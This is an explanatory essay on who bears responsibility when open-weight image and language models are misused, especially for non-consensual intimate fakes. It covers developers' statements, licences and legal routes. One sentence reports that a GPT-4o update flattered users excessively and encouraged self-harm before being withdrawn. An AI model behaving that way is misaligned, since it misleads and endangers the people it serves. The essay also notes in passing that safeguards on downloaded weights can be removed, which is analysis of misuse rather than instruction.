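# How developers of open AI models disclaim responsibility for misuse, and how courts and regulators have answered

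## What does a developer give up when it publishes a model?

Generative AI models produce text, images, video or sound on request. Some companies keep their models on their own computers and sell access. Others, among them Stability AI, Alibaba and Meta, have published models for anyone to download. People use the downloaded models for research, art and business, but also for harassment, including making sexual images of real people without their consent, known as non-consensual intimate imagery. The developer often replies that it made a general tool, much like image-editing software, and that only the user is responsible for how it was used. Courts, legislators and regulators have been responding to this neutral-tool argument since the first widely used image models came out in 2022. AI researchers also disagree about it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) reported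 that about half of researchers in natural language processing thought professionals should bear responsibility for the misuse of systems they release.

In a hypothetical case, a company trains an image model, publishes it free of charge and also sells access to a copy on its own servers. A stranger downloads the free version and retrains it to produce nudes. An app-maker builds the stranger's version into an app and charges for it. One of the app's customers uploads a photograph of a neighbour and gets back a fake intimate image of her. The neighbour has an obvious complaint against the customer. The company has never heard of the stranger, the app or the neighbour, and whether she also has a complaint against it depends on what it could have done and what the law expected of it.

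### Weights, downloads and hosted access

The developer publishes mostly a file of numbers, called weights. In training, it runs a very large number of examples through the model and adjusts the weights slightly each time, until the output is close to what the examples suggest it should be. The weights capture what the model has learned and, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains, define how it behaves. The model consists of the weights and a fairly short program that does the arithmetic, and anyone who has both can run it.

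An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Its developer can still keep the training data secret, forbid certain uses in the licence, or hold back useful parts of the system. When the Chinese company MiniMax released its video model H3, it kept closed the module for high-resolution output and the one that translates prompts for the model, The Decoder reported in *China's MiniMax H3 is the first open model*.

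With hosted access, the weights never leave the developer's computers. The user types a request into a website, or a customer's software sends one through a programming interface (API), and only the result comes back. Solaiman describes six levels of increasing openness: systems that nobody outside the company can use, staged release, hosted access, API access, downloadable systems, and fully open systems, whose data and code are also public. The step from API access to download matters most for control, because someone else then has a copy of the model.

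Anyone with a copy of the model can also change it. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model to a narrower purpose, using a small fraction of the data and computing power of the original training. A research group can use it to make a model handle a language that the developer neglected. The stranger in the example uses it to make nude images. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that DreamBooth, a technique that appeared in September 2022, could teach an image model what a particular person looks like from three to five photographs. The result of fine-tuning is often an adapter, a small file of extra weights that a user loads on top of the original model. Civitai, a website for sharing image and video models, reported that its users trained 446,000 adapters on the site in 2024.

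### What the developer can do, and until when

Before release, the developer decides nearly everything. It chooses the training data and can leave out sexual images. It can train the model to refuse certain requests, or train an image model to suppress an ability it has learned. It can ask outsiders to attack the model and see what it produces. If it plans to publish the weights, it can also fine-tune them for the worst use it can think of, as a stranger would. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a 2024 workshop with the software platform GitHub, includes the suggestion that open models should face stricter tests than hosted ones, since fewer remedies remain after release. The developer also chooses the licence, which may contain an acceptable use policy, a list of forbidden uses.

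Until a developer publishes a model's weights, it controls the pace of release. In 2019, OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months and studied possible harms between releases. A leak can end that control early. Stability AI first offered its image model Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, but according to Solaiman the weights leaked twelve days later.

A developer that hosts its model can keep acting against misuse after launch. Kamachee and colleagues cite DALL-E 2, an image model that OpenAI released through an API in April 2022. OpenAI reported that it blocked prompts that asked for explicit content or named celebrities, filtered the finished images, required users to register, suspended suspicious accounts and updated the system as problems came up. Researchers still got some sexual images out of it, but Kamachee and colleagues knew of no evidence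 that anyone had used DALL-E 2 at scale to make intimate fakes of particular people. A company that hosts its model can also leave such controls unused. In late December 2025, users of Grok, the model hosted by Elon Musk's company xAI, were producing up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour.

A developer that hosts a model can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse, revoke access, update safeguards and switch the model off. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) concludes that the developer loses all of these controls over weights on somebody else's machine. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.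 OpenAI withdrew the update. In August 2025 it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people have since downloaded more than three million times a month. If the same fault had turned up in that model, OpenAI could only have published a corrected version and asked everyone to switch.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that developers of open-weight models cannot guarantee that users adopt an update. Someone misusing the model has a reason to keep the old version. Filters do not help much, because they are separate programs that run beside the weights, and a user can delete the line of code that calls them, as anyone could with the filter on Stable Diffusion.

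The developer also cannot see how people use the model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes the indirect methods that remain. A developer can infer patterns from abuse of comparable hosted systems, examine modified versions that people post publicly, and exchange warnings with others in the field. It can also put a fingerprint into the weights to help trace a modified model to its source, although such marks are harder to preserve once other people can alter the file. The company might have learned from these methods that undressing apps exist and which model they run on, but it would not have seen the neighbour's picture.

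Both sides of the liability dispute start from this loss of control. A developer can say, correctly, that it had no power over the copy involved. Its critics answer that it gave up that power knowingly and could have chosen not to. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that irreversibility makes every step before release matter more. The loss is only partial, however. The company in the example cannot reach the stranger's copy, but it still runs its own service and decides what goes into the next version. It can also take the model off its official page, which stops casual downloaders, though not determined ones.

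The developer's loss of control also produces the benefits of publishing. People can run a model without sending their data to anyone, and adapt it to languages and trades the developer had no commercial reason to serve. Researchers can audit it and repeat one another's experiments. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* accepts these benefits but argues that developers should not publish the most capable systems. According to Solaiman, one of the most prominent arguments for access is that a few rich companies would otherwise hold most of the power over the technology.

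The stakes in either direction depend on what the copies can do, and by late 2026 they can do nearly as much as the best hosted models. Raschka (2026) compared language models on a common index in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, had a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag varies by skill. In October, *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity.

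MiniMax's H3 ranked first among all models for video editing and second for generating video from text, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. In September 2026, Alibaba released Qwen Image 2.1, an image model that beat Google's Nano Banana 2.0 on Alibaba's internal benchmarks. *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana* (Martindale, 2026) reports that it makes a high-quality picture in under thirty seconds on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. In 2023, Solaiman still counted hardware among the barriers to running a powerful model at home.

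### The chain from training data to user

Several parties stand between the company and the neighbour, and each adds something. The chain begins with whoever collects the training data, including the pictures from which a model learns what naked bodies look like. The first versions of Stable Diffusion learned from LAION-5B, a vast collection of captioned images from the web, which contained a substantial amount of pornography and also child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The developer then uses the data to train the model's weights, which is the expensive step, and few companies do it. Artificial Analysis' ranking of open-weight models that generate video with sound, *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*, contains six models from three companies.

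A distribution platform such as Hugging Face, GitHub or Civitai helps more people find and use a model by storing its files, making them searchable and hosting instructions. It can also take the model down, but this has limited effect if copies exist elsewhere. In May 2025 Civitai banned models that recreate the likeness of real people. According to Kamachee and colleagues, users then organised to save more than 5,000 of these models and reupload them to Hugging Face.

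The modifier, the stranger in the example, turns a general model into a specialised one. The *International AI Safety Report 2025*, in a November 2025 update, noted that people had fine-tuned numerous open-weight models specifically to perform harmful tasks or to disable safeguards. The app-maker then makes the specialised model easy to use. Its customer needs only a photograph and a means of payment, not a graphics card or any knowledge of fine-tuning. If the app-maker runs the model on its own servers, it has the controls that the developer lost, and could filter uploads, keep records and suspend accounts. Partnership on AI observes that a distribution platform is in much the same position when it lets visitors run models online. However, a company that sells an app for undressing people in photographs has little reason to use such controls.

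A user who makes a fake of a neighbour supplies both her photograph and the intention to make it. Nobody involved earlier, including the developer, had singled her out, and this is the strongest fact in the developer's favour.

Real chains are less orderly. A user with some skill can download the model directly, without an app. People upload modified models, and others modify those again. One company can also hold several places in the chain. The company in the example is only the developer when someone downloads its free model, but it also provides the app to its paying customers. Partnership on AI warns that in such complicated chains, no one may end up taking responsibility. Kamachee and colleagues call developers and distribution platforms the bottlenecks because there are few of them and many modifiers and users. That gives a regulator a practical reason to start with the developer,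 though it does not by itself give the neighbour a legal claim.

### The legal routes to the developer

There are several legal routes to holding a developer responsible, and their details differ from country to country. The most direct is to claim that the developer itself broke the law, which doesn't require anyone else to have done wrong. Copying protected pictures to train the model may break the law, and so may distributing a file whose contents are illegal. If the fake had come from the company's hosted service, the neighbour could argue that the company made it, on its own computers. That argument is much harder to make about a downloaded copy, which runs on somebody else's computer.

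Secondary liability is responsibility for helping or inducing someone else's wrong. The claimant must show that the customer committed a wrong and then connect the developer to it, usually by showing that the developer either knew of the wrong and materially contributed to it, or encouraged it. Some branches of law instead accept proof that the developer profited from the wrong and had the power to stop it. Knowledge is often hard to prove, because a company may be quite sure that some people will misuse its model and still know nothing about the customer in question.

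To succeed in negligence, the neighbour would have to show that the company owed her a duty of reasonable care, breached it, and thereby caused a kind of harm that a reasonable developer would have foreseen. A court would compare the company's conduct with what a careful company would have done, so its choice of training data and its tests before release would be evidence. But courts hesitate to hold one person liable for another's deliberate wrong, and the deliberate acts of three other people separate the company from the neighbour's harm.

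Under product liability law, the maker or supplier of a defective product is liable for the harm the defect causes, often without any proof of fault. Depending on the country, a product is defective if it is less safe than people may reasonably expect, or if the maker could have adopted a reasonable safer design. The neighbour would first have to show that a free file of model weights is a product. She would then have to show that the defect existed when the company published the file and was not introduced by the stranger's fine-tuning.

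Criminal complicity means helping or encouraging another person to commit a crime. The state brings the case and must meet a higher standard of proof than a civil claimant. In most legal systems the prosecutor must also show that the helper intended to assist, or at least knew what they were assisting, so careless publication will rarely be enough. Legislators can remove the need to prove complicity by creating a separate offence of making or supplying a certain kind of tool. The prosecutor then need not prove that anyone used it.

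Finally, a regulatory duty is an obligation that a statute places directly on developers, such as assessing risks, documenting how they trained a model or keeping illegal material out of it. A public authority enforces the duty with orders and fines. It can act before anyone suffers harm, and no injured person has to sue. The duty's reach depends largely on which businesses the statute covers, whether publishing weights for free counts as putting something on the market, and whether the statute exempts open models.

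## What do developers say when others misuse their models?

Developers' answers to complaints about misuse have changed little since 2022. Most of the early answers came from Emad Mostaque, who founded Stability AI and was its chief executive when Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022.

### What Stability AI told the public and Congress

Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, the announcement that accompanied the weights, described the licence as focused on "the ethical and legal use of the model as your responsibility". Anyone who passed the model on had to pass on the licence too. The software came with a filter, on by default, to remove images "that may not be desired by the model user", and users could easily adjust it. Such a filter spares users pictures they don't want, but it does little for the neighbour in the example, because the customer wants the picture.

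Mostaque gave his reasons that month to Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist. He was more worried about whether the public would have access to AI than about the harm his software could cause, and he did not want "a bunch of self-appointed people in Palo Alto" to control such models. He expected 99 percent of users to have good intentions. As for the rest, he said fake images were on the rise anyway and people would learn to distrust photographs. When Olson said the name Stability was ironic, he replied that "the instability and chaos was coming anyway".

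In September 2022, Mostaque compared Stable Diffusion to Photoshop when discussing sexual deepfakes. He said that making them "breaks the license terms" and that the software already filtered out such images, although technically skilled people could get around the filter. He placed the onus "upon the person doing something illegal", who could just as well use Photoshop to put somebody's head on a naked body. He also compared Stable Diffusion to Excel when discussing artists' jobs, telling the BBC for its article *Art is dead Dude* that Excel had not put accountants out of work. Stability AI used that line as the summary when it listed the article on its website, with the date 13 September 2022.

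Mostaque also said in 2022 that it was "peoples' responsibility as to whether they are ethical, moral and legal" in using the technology. A computer scientist who specialises in detecting faked images quoted the remark in The Conversation and disagreed, arguing that technologists should build in protections before predictable harms occur. Mostaque himself told The Verge, in *Anyone can use this AI art generator*, that people had used the model to create "amazingly hateful things". In October, after Stability had raised $101 million, he described the model on the podcast Hard Fork (2022) as "one of the ultimate tools for freedom of expression".

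The company's submissions to Congress the next year were more careful. In a letter of 13 May 2023, Stability AI (2023) told a Senate subcommittee that there was "no single 'gatekeeper' in AI". It listed seven kinds of actor who may have different responsibilities: suppliers of computing power, compilers of datasets, model developers, firms that host models, makers of applications, users, and platforms, such as social media sites, where the results circulate. It acknowledged that one company may play several of these parts. Four days later it submitted *Implications of AI for the Creative Process*, a paper mainly about artists and copyright, to the House of Representatives. The paper grouped image models with paintbrushes, typewriters and Photoshop, and said that with all of them "the user ultimately determines the content and usage of any generated material".

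Ben Brooks, Stability's head of public policy, gave the fullest statement in late 2023, in *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*. He called models "components in a tool, not independent agents", and described four lines of defence against misuse. Developers can make a model safer before release, and companies that host it can filter requests and results. Ordinary law on fraud, defamation or intimate imagery applies to users, and other software can detect harmful content once it circulates. Brooks conceded that open models pose "unique challenges" for preventing misuse. He asked Congress to avoid "novel liability rules" and rely on "ordinary product liability principles". That goes further than Mostaque did, since product liability law covers makers and suppliers.

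### Meta, Mistral and "regulate applications, not models"

Meta offered its language model LLaMA to researchers in February 2023, and the weights soon leaked. Users built sexual chatbots with it, some of which acted out rape and abuse. When The Washington Post asked about them, a Meta spokesperson answered that open source was "a positive force to advance technology" and that Meta had shared LLaMA with researchers so they could help evaluate and improve it. The reply, which Harrison Dupré quotes in *People Are Using Meta’s New AI to Make Graphic Sexbots*, did not mention the chatbots or who should be held responsible for them.

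Meta published the next version, Llama 2, that July. Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, defended the decision by appealing to "the wisdom of crowds", according to GPB's *Meta president of global affairs Nick Clegg expresses confidence*. He said an "army of experts" could follow how people used the model. But Meta evidently recognized that publishing a model could be a mistake, because a month earlier it had dropped a plan to publish Voicebox, a model that imitates human voices, for fear that people would use it to deceive.

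Meta released Llama 2 with a Responsible Use Guide for developers building on the model. New America observed in *Responsible Use* (2023) that Meta was relying on these developers to foresee how others might abuse their products, to try abusing the products themselves, and to guard against the problems they found. New America thought this was a lot to ask, though not too much, and complained that the guide gave too little specific help. Such a guide can help well-meaning developers do better work, but it is no use against someone who intends to misuse the model.

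The French company Mistral released its first model in September 2023 by posting only a download link. 404 Media found that the model would readily give instructions for killing one's wife and discuss the benefits of ethnic cleansing. The publication interpreted the way Mistral released the model as an "ideological statement".

Publishers of open models have also tried to settle responsibility in advance by asking legislators to regulate applications rather than models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, argued for this in 2023 while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, did so repeatedly. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, made the same argument in April 2024 when he opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest models. Willison (2024) quotes him as writing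 that if the creators of general-purpose tools were liable, only "big businesses with well funded legal teams" could create them. Howard wanted rules for the use of AI where the potential for harm is greatest, such as in healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

The best reason for this division of labour is that the company selling a product knows more about how it will be used than the developer of the model inside it. A company that sells a diagnostic program to hospitals knows who will use it, for what, and what happens when it goes wrong. The model's developer knows none of this and cannot test for every trade in which someone might use the model. The rule also spares universities and small firms that publish models and cannot afford compliance departments.

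This position fits intimate fakes less well. Howard's examples are fields with identifiable operators, many of whom already answer to a regulator. An undressing app may have an anonymous owner in another country, and someone who runs a model at home may not use a commercial application. Even Stability qualified the position, suggesting in its letter of May 2023 that authorities consider security guidelines for organisations that develop certain highly capable models.

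### The search engine and the letter of July 2026

NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (31 May 2026) quotes Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who makes software for altering released models but is not a model developer himself. He described AI as an information processing and retrieval system similar to a search engine, and said that criminals' use of it is "a corollary of what AI models are: namely, tools".

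Mostaque had already called Stable Diffusion a "generative search engine" in 2022, one that shows people anything they can imagine, whereas Google shows them pictures that exist. In its May 2023 paper for the House, Stability AI said that its models were not a "search engine for existing content". The company was discussing copyright and wanted to establish that a model makes new works and does not store old ones. The two statements are compatible, but the second weakens the comparison as a defence. A search engine's operator can say that somebody else made and posted the offending picture, but the picture of the neighbour did not exist until the model generated it.

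Two months later, the industry restated the case for open models, hardly mentioning individual misuse in its opening argument. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, describes the programmers of the 1980s who published their code when others believed that software would advance only under tight company control. Open-source software now supports most of the internet. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip-maker Nvidia, shared the letter on X, and Fortune (2026) quotes its claim that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity, accelerate innovation and diffusion". Twenty-five companies had signed by then. By 2 August there were 235, including Amazon and OpenAI, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), which also quotes the letter's reply to the safety objection that closed models are not inherently safe either,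 since people can breach or misuse them.

The signatories were responding to reports that US officials might restrict Chinese open-weight models. Critics had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban. In *Our position on open-weights models*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), denied this and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". As Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) summarised it, he objected to models with dangerous capabilities, whose weights nobody can revoke or update after release. Both sides had money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and, as Axios noted, every additional model creates demand for Nvidia's chips.

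### Six separate claims

Developers and their allies make six different claims, and they tend to run several together, as Mostaque did in his comments to the BBC. Each claim needs its own kind of evidence.

A developer can call a model a neutral tool while admitting that it can do harm. The argument requires only that the model has many lawful uses, that the same ability serves good and bad ones, and that the developer did not steer it towards the bad. A model that can draw a convincing human body is useful to a medical illustrator as well as to the customer in the example. The comparison with Photoshop is weakest on skill. Olson granted that Photoshop might still produce the better fake of a politician, but Stable Diffusion was free and required far less skill, since anyone could keep generating images until a convincing one appeared. The image model supplies skill that a forger using Photoshop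 would need to have, and it acquired that skill in training from data that the developer chose.

Hardly anyone disputes that the user is a wrongdoer. The developer's best argument here is that the user alone chose the victim, knew she had not consented and could have stopped at any time, and that prosecuting such users does not burden honest ones. Brooks therefore urged Congress to revisit the law on misusing a person's likeness. The argument is not limited to open models, since Elon Musk also promised consequences for users when the hosted model Grok was producing illegal images. But the user's guilt does not clear the developer, because more than one party can be responsible for the same wrong, and the law often holds both a thief and the thief's supplier liable for a theft.

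Sometimes a developer replies that someone else released the model. This can be a complete answer, because nobody should have to answer for another organisation's decision. Several organisations were indeed involved in creating Stable Diffusion. Stability wrote to the Senate that it had "collaborated with research partners" on the release and that it filtered unsafe images from the training data of versions "developed exclusively by Stability AI". It did not say who was responsible for the other versions. In August 2022, however, the company announced the public release on its own website and referred to the earlier version for researchers as "our release". Stability's lawyers later argued over this point in court.

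Developers can also say that their licence forbade the misuse. This claim is strongest as evidence of the developer's intent, since a company that bans intimate fakes in writing is not inviting anyone to make them, and a user who ignores the ban cannot plead ignorance. But the ban is also evidence that the company foresaw the misuse, which helps a victim who sues it for negligence.

Developers who claim that they could not have prevented misuse may mean that users can remove any safeguard from a file they possess, or that the harm would have happened without them. Mostaque meant the second when he spoke of chaos that was coming anyway, and he told Olson that developers in Russia had already replicated his model. Brooks argued along the same lines, but more carefully, when he asked legislators to assess the "incremental risk" of catastrophic misuse, meaning the risk that a model adds to what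 people can already do. It seems fair to judge a release by the difference it makes, but that difference can include changes in what other developers do. The Conversation reported that OpenAI loosened its restrictions on images of recognisable people shortly after Stability's announcement, and concluded that Stability had made its competitors' caution largely irrelevant. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew argued in 2022 that OpenAI's publication of its work on DALL-E 2 had itself led to copycat models, that both companies' efforts to avoid misuse had foreseeably failed, and that both shared responsibility for the harms.

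Finally, developers say that the gains in privacy, research and competition from publishing a model outweigh the harm. This is probably their best argument, and a developer can make it while admitting that its model helped to hurt the neighbour. If the argument is right, it is a reason to allow publication, but it does not settle who should pay for the damage. Most countries consider cars worth having and still make manufacturers pay for some of the injuries cars cause. Most of the benefits also go to people other than the neighbour who was harmed.

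A developer may make all six claims at once, as a defendant may plead several defences, but some of them fit together poorly. Brooks's four lines of defence depend on a developer's precautions doing some good, which is hard to reconcile with the view that precautions are useless. And a company that takes credit for what strangers create with its model can be asked why it should bear none of the blame for misuse. It can answer that it intended the creations but not the misuse. That difference is real, but it counts for less in negligence and product liability, which do not require intent.

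### The "wild west"

Journalists and critics often call open AI a "wild west". None of the developers quoted above used the phrase, which comes from the politics of the internet and does not suit their argument. In 1990 John Perry Barlow, a Wyoming cattle rancher and Grateful Dead lyricist, wrote that cyberspace was like the nineteenth-century American West in being vast, unmapped and legally ambiguous. Alarmed by police raids on computer users, he helped to found the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, that year. Barlow liked the frontier, and in his 1996 "Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace" he told governments that they had no sovereignty there and that its inhabitants would make their own rules.

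Officials later used the same image to argue for more law. In 2015 Barack Obama called the cyber world a "wild, wild West" and said people expected the government to be the sheriff. In 2021 Gary Gensler, then chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, used it to describe cryptocurrency markets when he asked for more power to protect investors.

Writing about open AI has mostly used the image in this second sense. Olson called Stable Diffusion a "free-for-all" whose use would be "largely unpoliced", and regretted the lack of oversight. The Decoder was more resigned, writing after the LLaMA leak that such technology would find its way "into the wild" whatever the responsible companies did. In 2026 Andy Ogles, a Republican congressman, said after a demonstration of altered models that some of this software was available on "kind of the black market". NPR pointed out that the sites,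 Hugging Face and GitHub, are not black markets. They are well-known companies with terms of service, and regulators can contact them.

The metaphor describes the law poorly, because fraud, defamation and, in many places, intimate fakes are illegal whatever software the offender uses. Developers say so themselves, and they have to, because telling the neighbour that the user is responsible would be little comfort if no law applied to users. The metaphor describes enforcement better, since the police may never find the customer or the stranger. It can also serve as an excuse by making lawlessness seem natural, even though somebody decided to publish the model. Mostaque's remark about chaos comes closest to using it that way.

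When AI companies call a model "frontier", they usually mean that it is one of the most capable of its time, not that the law has yet to cover it.

### What volunteers say

People with no company to protect were making the same claims before Stability and Meta, which had investors and lawyers to think of. In June 2022, two months before Stable Diffusion came out, Widder, Nafus and colleagues reported interviews with members of a volunteer project that makes face-swapping software for video, in *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*. The project had no corporate owner and accepted donations. It published a statement against non-consensual and unethical uses, and banned people from its chat server for even discussing sexual content.

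A project leader posted the invitation to be interviewed, and eleven people took part. All were men, mostly from the United States and Europe, and the most common age group was 35 to 44. They wrote and tested code, supported users, moderated discussions or made videos, as hobbyists or professionals. The typical participant had programmed for seven years and been with the project for two. Most interviews lasted about an hour. The researchers also watched the project's chat rooms and its work on GitHub, then sorted the transcripts by theme.

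Several participants considered the software just a tool. One said nobody blames the makers of paint and canvas, and that blaming Photoshop for a swapped face would be "ridiculous". Many also thought the technology was inevitable. A leader, discussing the likelihood that someone had used the software to try to influence an election, said that person would otherwise have found another app. Others expected deleting the project to achieve nothing, because everyone would still have a copy.

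The third theme was the licence, which leaders described as limiting what they could do about misuse. The project used the GNU General Public License, which grants what the free software movement calls Freedom 0, the freedom to run a program for any purpose. "There are no restrictions on it. And we can't do anything about that," one leader said. Widder and colleagues point out that a leader who complained of having no control had helped choose the licence. By the time of the interviews, changing it would have required the consent of many anonymous contributors.

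They also had more control over misuse than they said. They refused technical help to anyone who wanted to make pornography, and banned people who asked for it. They had considered a filter for sexual content but rejected it, partly because users could remove it and partly because they feared users would move to a copy of the project with no ethical rules. One participant disagreed, saying that people who want to make such videos are not very interested in how the software works, so a built-in restriction "would stop a lot of people already", though it would not stop very good programmers. Another leader sometimes learned from crash reports that people were using the software for pornography. He tried not to read those details, because he needed the reports to fix bugs.

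The risk of losing their audience also led developers who had believed they could do nothing about misuse to take several steps to address it. Google had removed the project from its search results, and GitHub had put the project's page behind a login. A project leader said the public statement on ethics was a response to such measures, and he adopted a code of conduct as a condition for lifting the login requirement.

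Eleven volunteers from one project cannot represent all open-source developers, let alone companies. The researchers chose this project because it was unusually willing to discuss ethics, while a rival project linked directly to a pornographic website. The interviews do make it unlikely that the claims are merely a legal strategy, since people who sincerely disliked the misuse believed them. Their sincerity does not make the claims true, however, and the software's record gives reason to doubt them. Widder and colleagues cite a 2019 study which found that 96 percent of deepfakes online were non-consensual pornography.

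### The problem of many hands

Stability's list of seven actors and the volunteers' talk of other apps are both examples of what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the "problem of many hands" in 1980. He was writing about government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in the 1990s. Many people work on a large program, and when it fails, each can blame the others, so nobody answers for the harm. She also thought software companies made accountability harder by claiming all the rights of ownership while disclaiming liability.

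Some writers expected open source to reduce the problem. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf argued in 2003 that when code is public, anyone can see who wrote which line, and other programmers will reject careless work. Widder and colleagues accept this for what they call implementation harms, which come from faults that better code or data could fix. For example, one of their participants described a closed-source deepfake app that contained a hidden cryptocurrency miner. Use-based harms, however, occur when the software works as intended and a user turns it to a harmful purpose. There is no faulty line to trace, and open code helps abusers as well as reviewers. This limits the analogy with open-source software in the letter of July 2026, because thousands of volunteers may make a program more secure without making anyone less likely to misuse it.

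In the example, the company can say that it made no undressing app, and the stranger can say that he sold nothing. The app-maker did not choose the neighbour, and the customer only used a product that somebody else was selling. These statements are all true, but they excuse everyone only if responsibility is a fixed quantity, so that whatever one person bears reduces what is left for the rest. Morality does not usually work like that. If two people push a car off a cliff, neither is only half to blame. Thompson's solution was to ask what each official had contributed, knowingly and freely, and not to accept the number of colleagues as an excuse.

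Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source web-publishing software Drupal and strongly supports open weights, reached a similar conclusion in *Responsibility follows control* in July 2026. He grants that open weights make it "harder to say who is responsible", because they divide control among several parties. He would hold each party responsible for the decisions it controlled. The Drupal project, for example, is responsible for how it handles a security flaw, but not for a fraudulent website merely because its owner used Drupal. American law already divides duties this way for cars. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet safety standards, drivers need a licence, and in many states a bar that serves a visibly drunk customer can be liable for the crash.

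Responsibility then depends largely on when one looks for control. Buytaert looks at the time each decision was made, and he counts training, testing and release among the developer's decisions. The developer had no control at the time of the harm, but if only that mattered, a company could shed its responsibility by publishing the weights. By Buytaert's standard, the company in the example is responsible for what it put into the training data, though not for the customer's choice of victim. It is also responsible for whether it checked, before publishing, how easily a stranger could turn the model into one that undresses people.

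## Does forbidding misuse in a licence shift responsibility to the user?

Stability AI told Congress in May 2023 that people used Stable Diffusion "subject to our ethical use license". It meant the *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* licence, dated 22 August 2022. The copyright line lists two researchers, Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser, and unnamed contributors, but doesn't name Stability. A RAIL is a responsible AI licence, and the open kind lets people freely use and redistribute a model, subject to restrictions on how they use it, according to the RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*. Stable Diffusion's version was adapted from the licence for BLOOM, a language model.

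### What the licences forbid

The Stable Diffusion licence lets anyone copy, modify and redistribute the model free of charge, but bans the uses listed in an attachment. Clause 4 is meant to bind later users to these bans. Anyone who passes on the model, or a modified version of it, must include the same bans in their agreement with the next person as "an enforceable provision", and must tell that person about them. This also applies to anyone who keeps the file and lets others use the model over the internet. The stranger in the example may put his version under a different licence, and the app-maker may write its own terms, but both must keep the bans.

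The attachment does not mention intimate fakes or forbid retraining the model to produce nudes. It forbids using the model to break the law, harass or defame anyone, exploit minors or give medical advice. In 2022 many places had no law against making a sexual fake of an adult, and a customer who keeps the picture to himself is not obviously harassing anybody. Other early licences had similar restrictions. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) analysed 77 clauses from seven AI licences and found that almost all the licences covered discrimination, disinformation and violations of the law.

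Stability AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), in force since 31 July 2025, explicitly bans non-consensual intimate imagery, along with all depictions of sexual acts. It applies even to people who run the weights on their own computers under Stability's research, community or enterprise licences, but it does not mention the 2022 licence. If Stability learns of a violation, it may cut off the user's access to its products and services, which would penalise a paying customer but have little effect on someone who already has the weights.

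Meta's terms look more like a commercial contract. People accept the *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) by clicking a button, or simply by using or distributing any part of the model. They must give a copy of the agreement to anyone they pass the model to, and they must follow the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which the agreement incorporates. Under the policy, they agree not to "use, or allow others to use" the model for harassment, child exploitation or impersonating someone without consent, among many other things. The policy also forbids removing safety measures, which most people who fine-tune a model for misuse would want to do, and gives an email address for reporting violations. Meta may end the agreement after any breach, and the user must then delete the model.

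Many developers set no limits on use. Apache 2.0, a licence written for ordinary software, lets people use, change and sell a work as long as they pass on the licence and certain notices. Meta chose it for an open-weight model in August 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). A developer who wants to call its licence open source has little choice but to allow all uses, because the Open Source Initiative, which approves such licences, rejects any that discriminate against a field of activity.

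### "As is", liability and indemnity

Developers supply models "as is" under Apache 2.0, the Stable Diffusion licence and the Llama licence. The phrase disclaims warranties, which are promises about quality that the law may otherwise read into a transaction, such as that the model suits the user's purpose or infringes nobody's rights. The disclaimer therefore prevents a user from complaining about bad pictures, but it doesn't address the harm a well-made picture does to a neighbour.

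A further clause excludes liability. Under the Stable Diffusion licence, which follows Apache almost word for word here, no contributor shall be "liable to You for damages", where "You" is the person using the model or exercising rights under the licence. Even for that person, the exclusion does not apply where the law requires liability, for example for deliberate and grossly negligent acts. Meta's clause mentions negligence and product liability, but it excludes only lost profits and indirect, punitive and similar damages. It omits the words "to you", but that probably makes no difference to the neighbour, since two parties cannot waive the rights of a third.

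The indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's losses, comes closest to shifting responsibility. Llama 4 users promise to cover Meta's losses if a third party brings a claim arising from their use or distribution of the model, and Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) contains the same promise. If the company in the example had such a clause, the neighbour could still sue it. If she won, the company would pay her and then try to recover the money from the stranger, if it could find him and he had any. The clause can pass the cost to the stranger, but it does not affect the neighbour's claim, and it would be pointless if nobody could bring such a claim.

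Meta's licence lists the clauses that still apply after the agreement ends, and the indemnity is not among them. Meta might therefore weaken its own right to be paid under the indemnity if it ends a misuser's licence. The Stable Diffusion licence contains no general indemnity. A distributor has to indemnify others only if it chooses to offer its own customers a warranty or similar protection.

### Who has agreed, and who could sue

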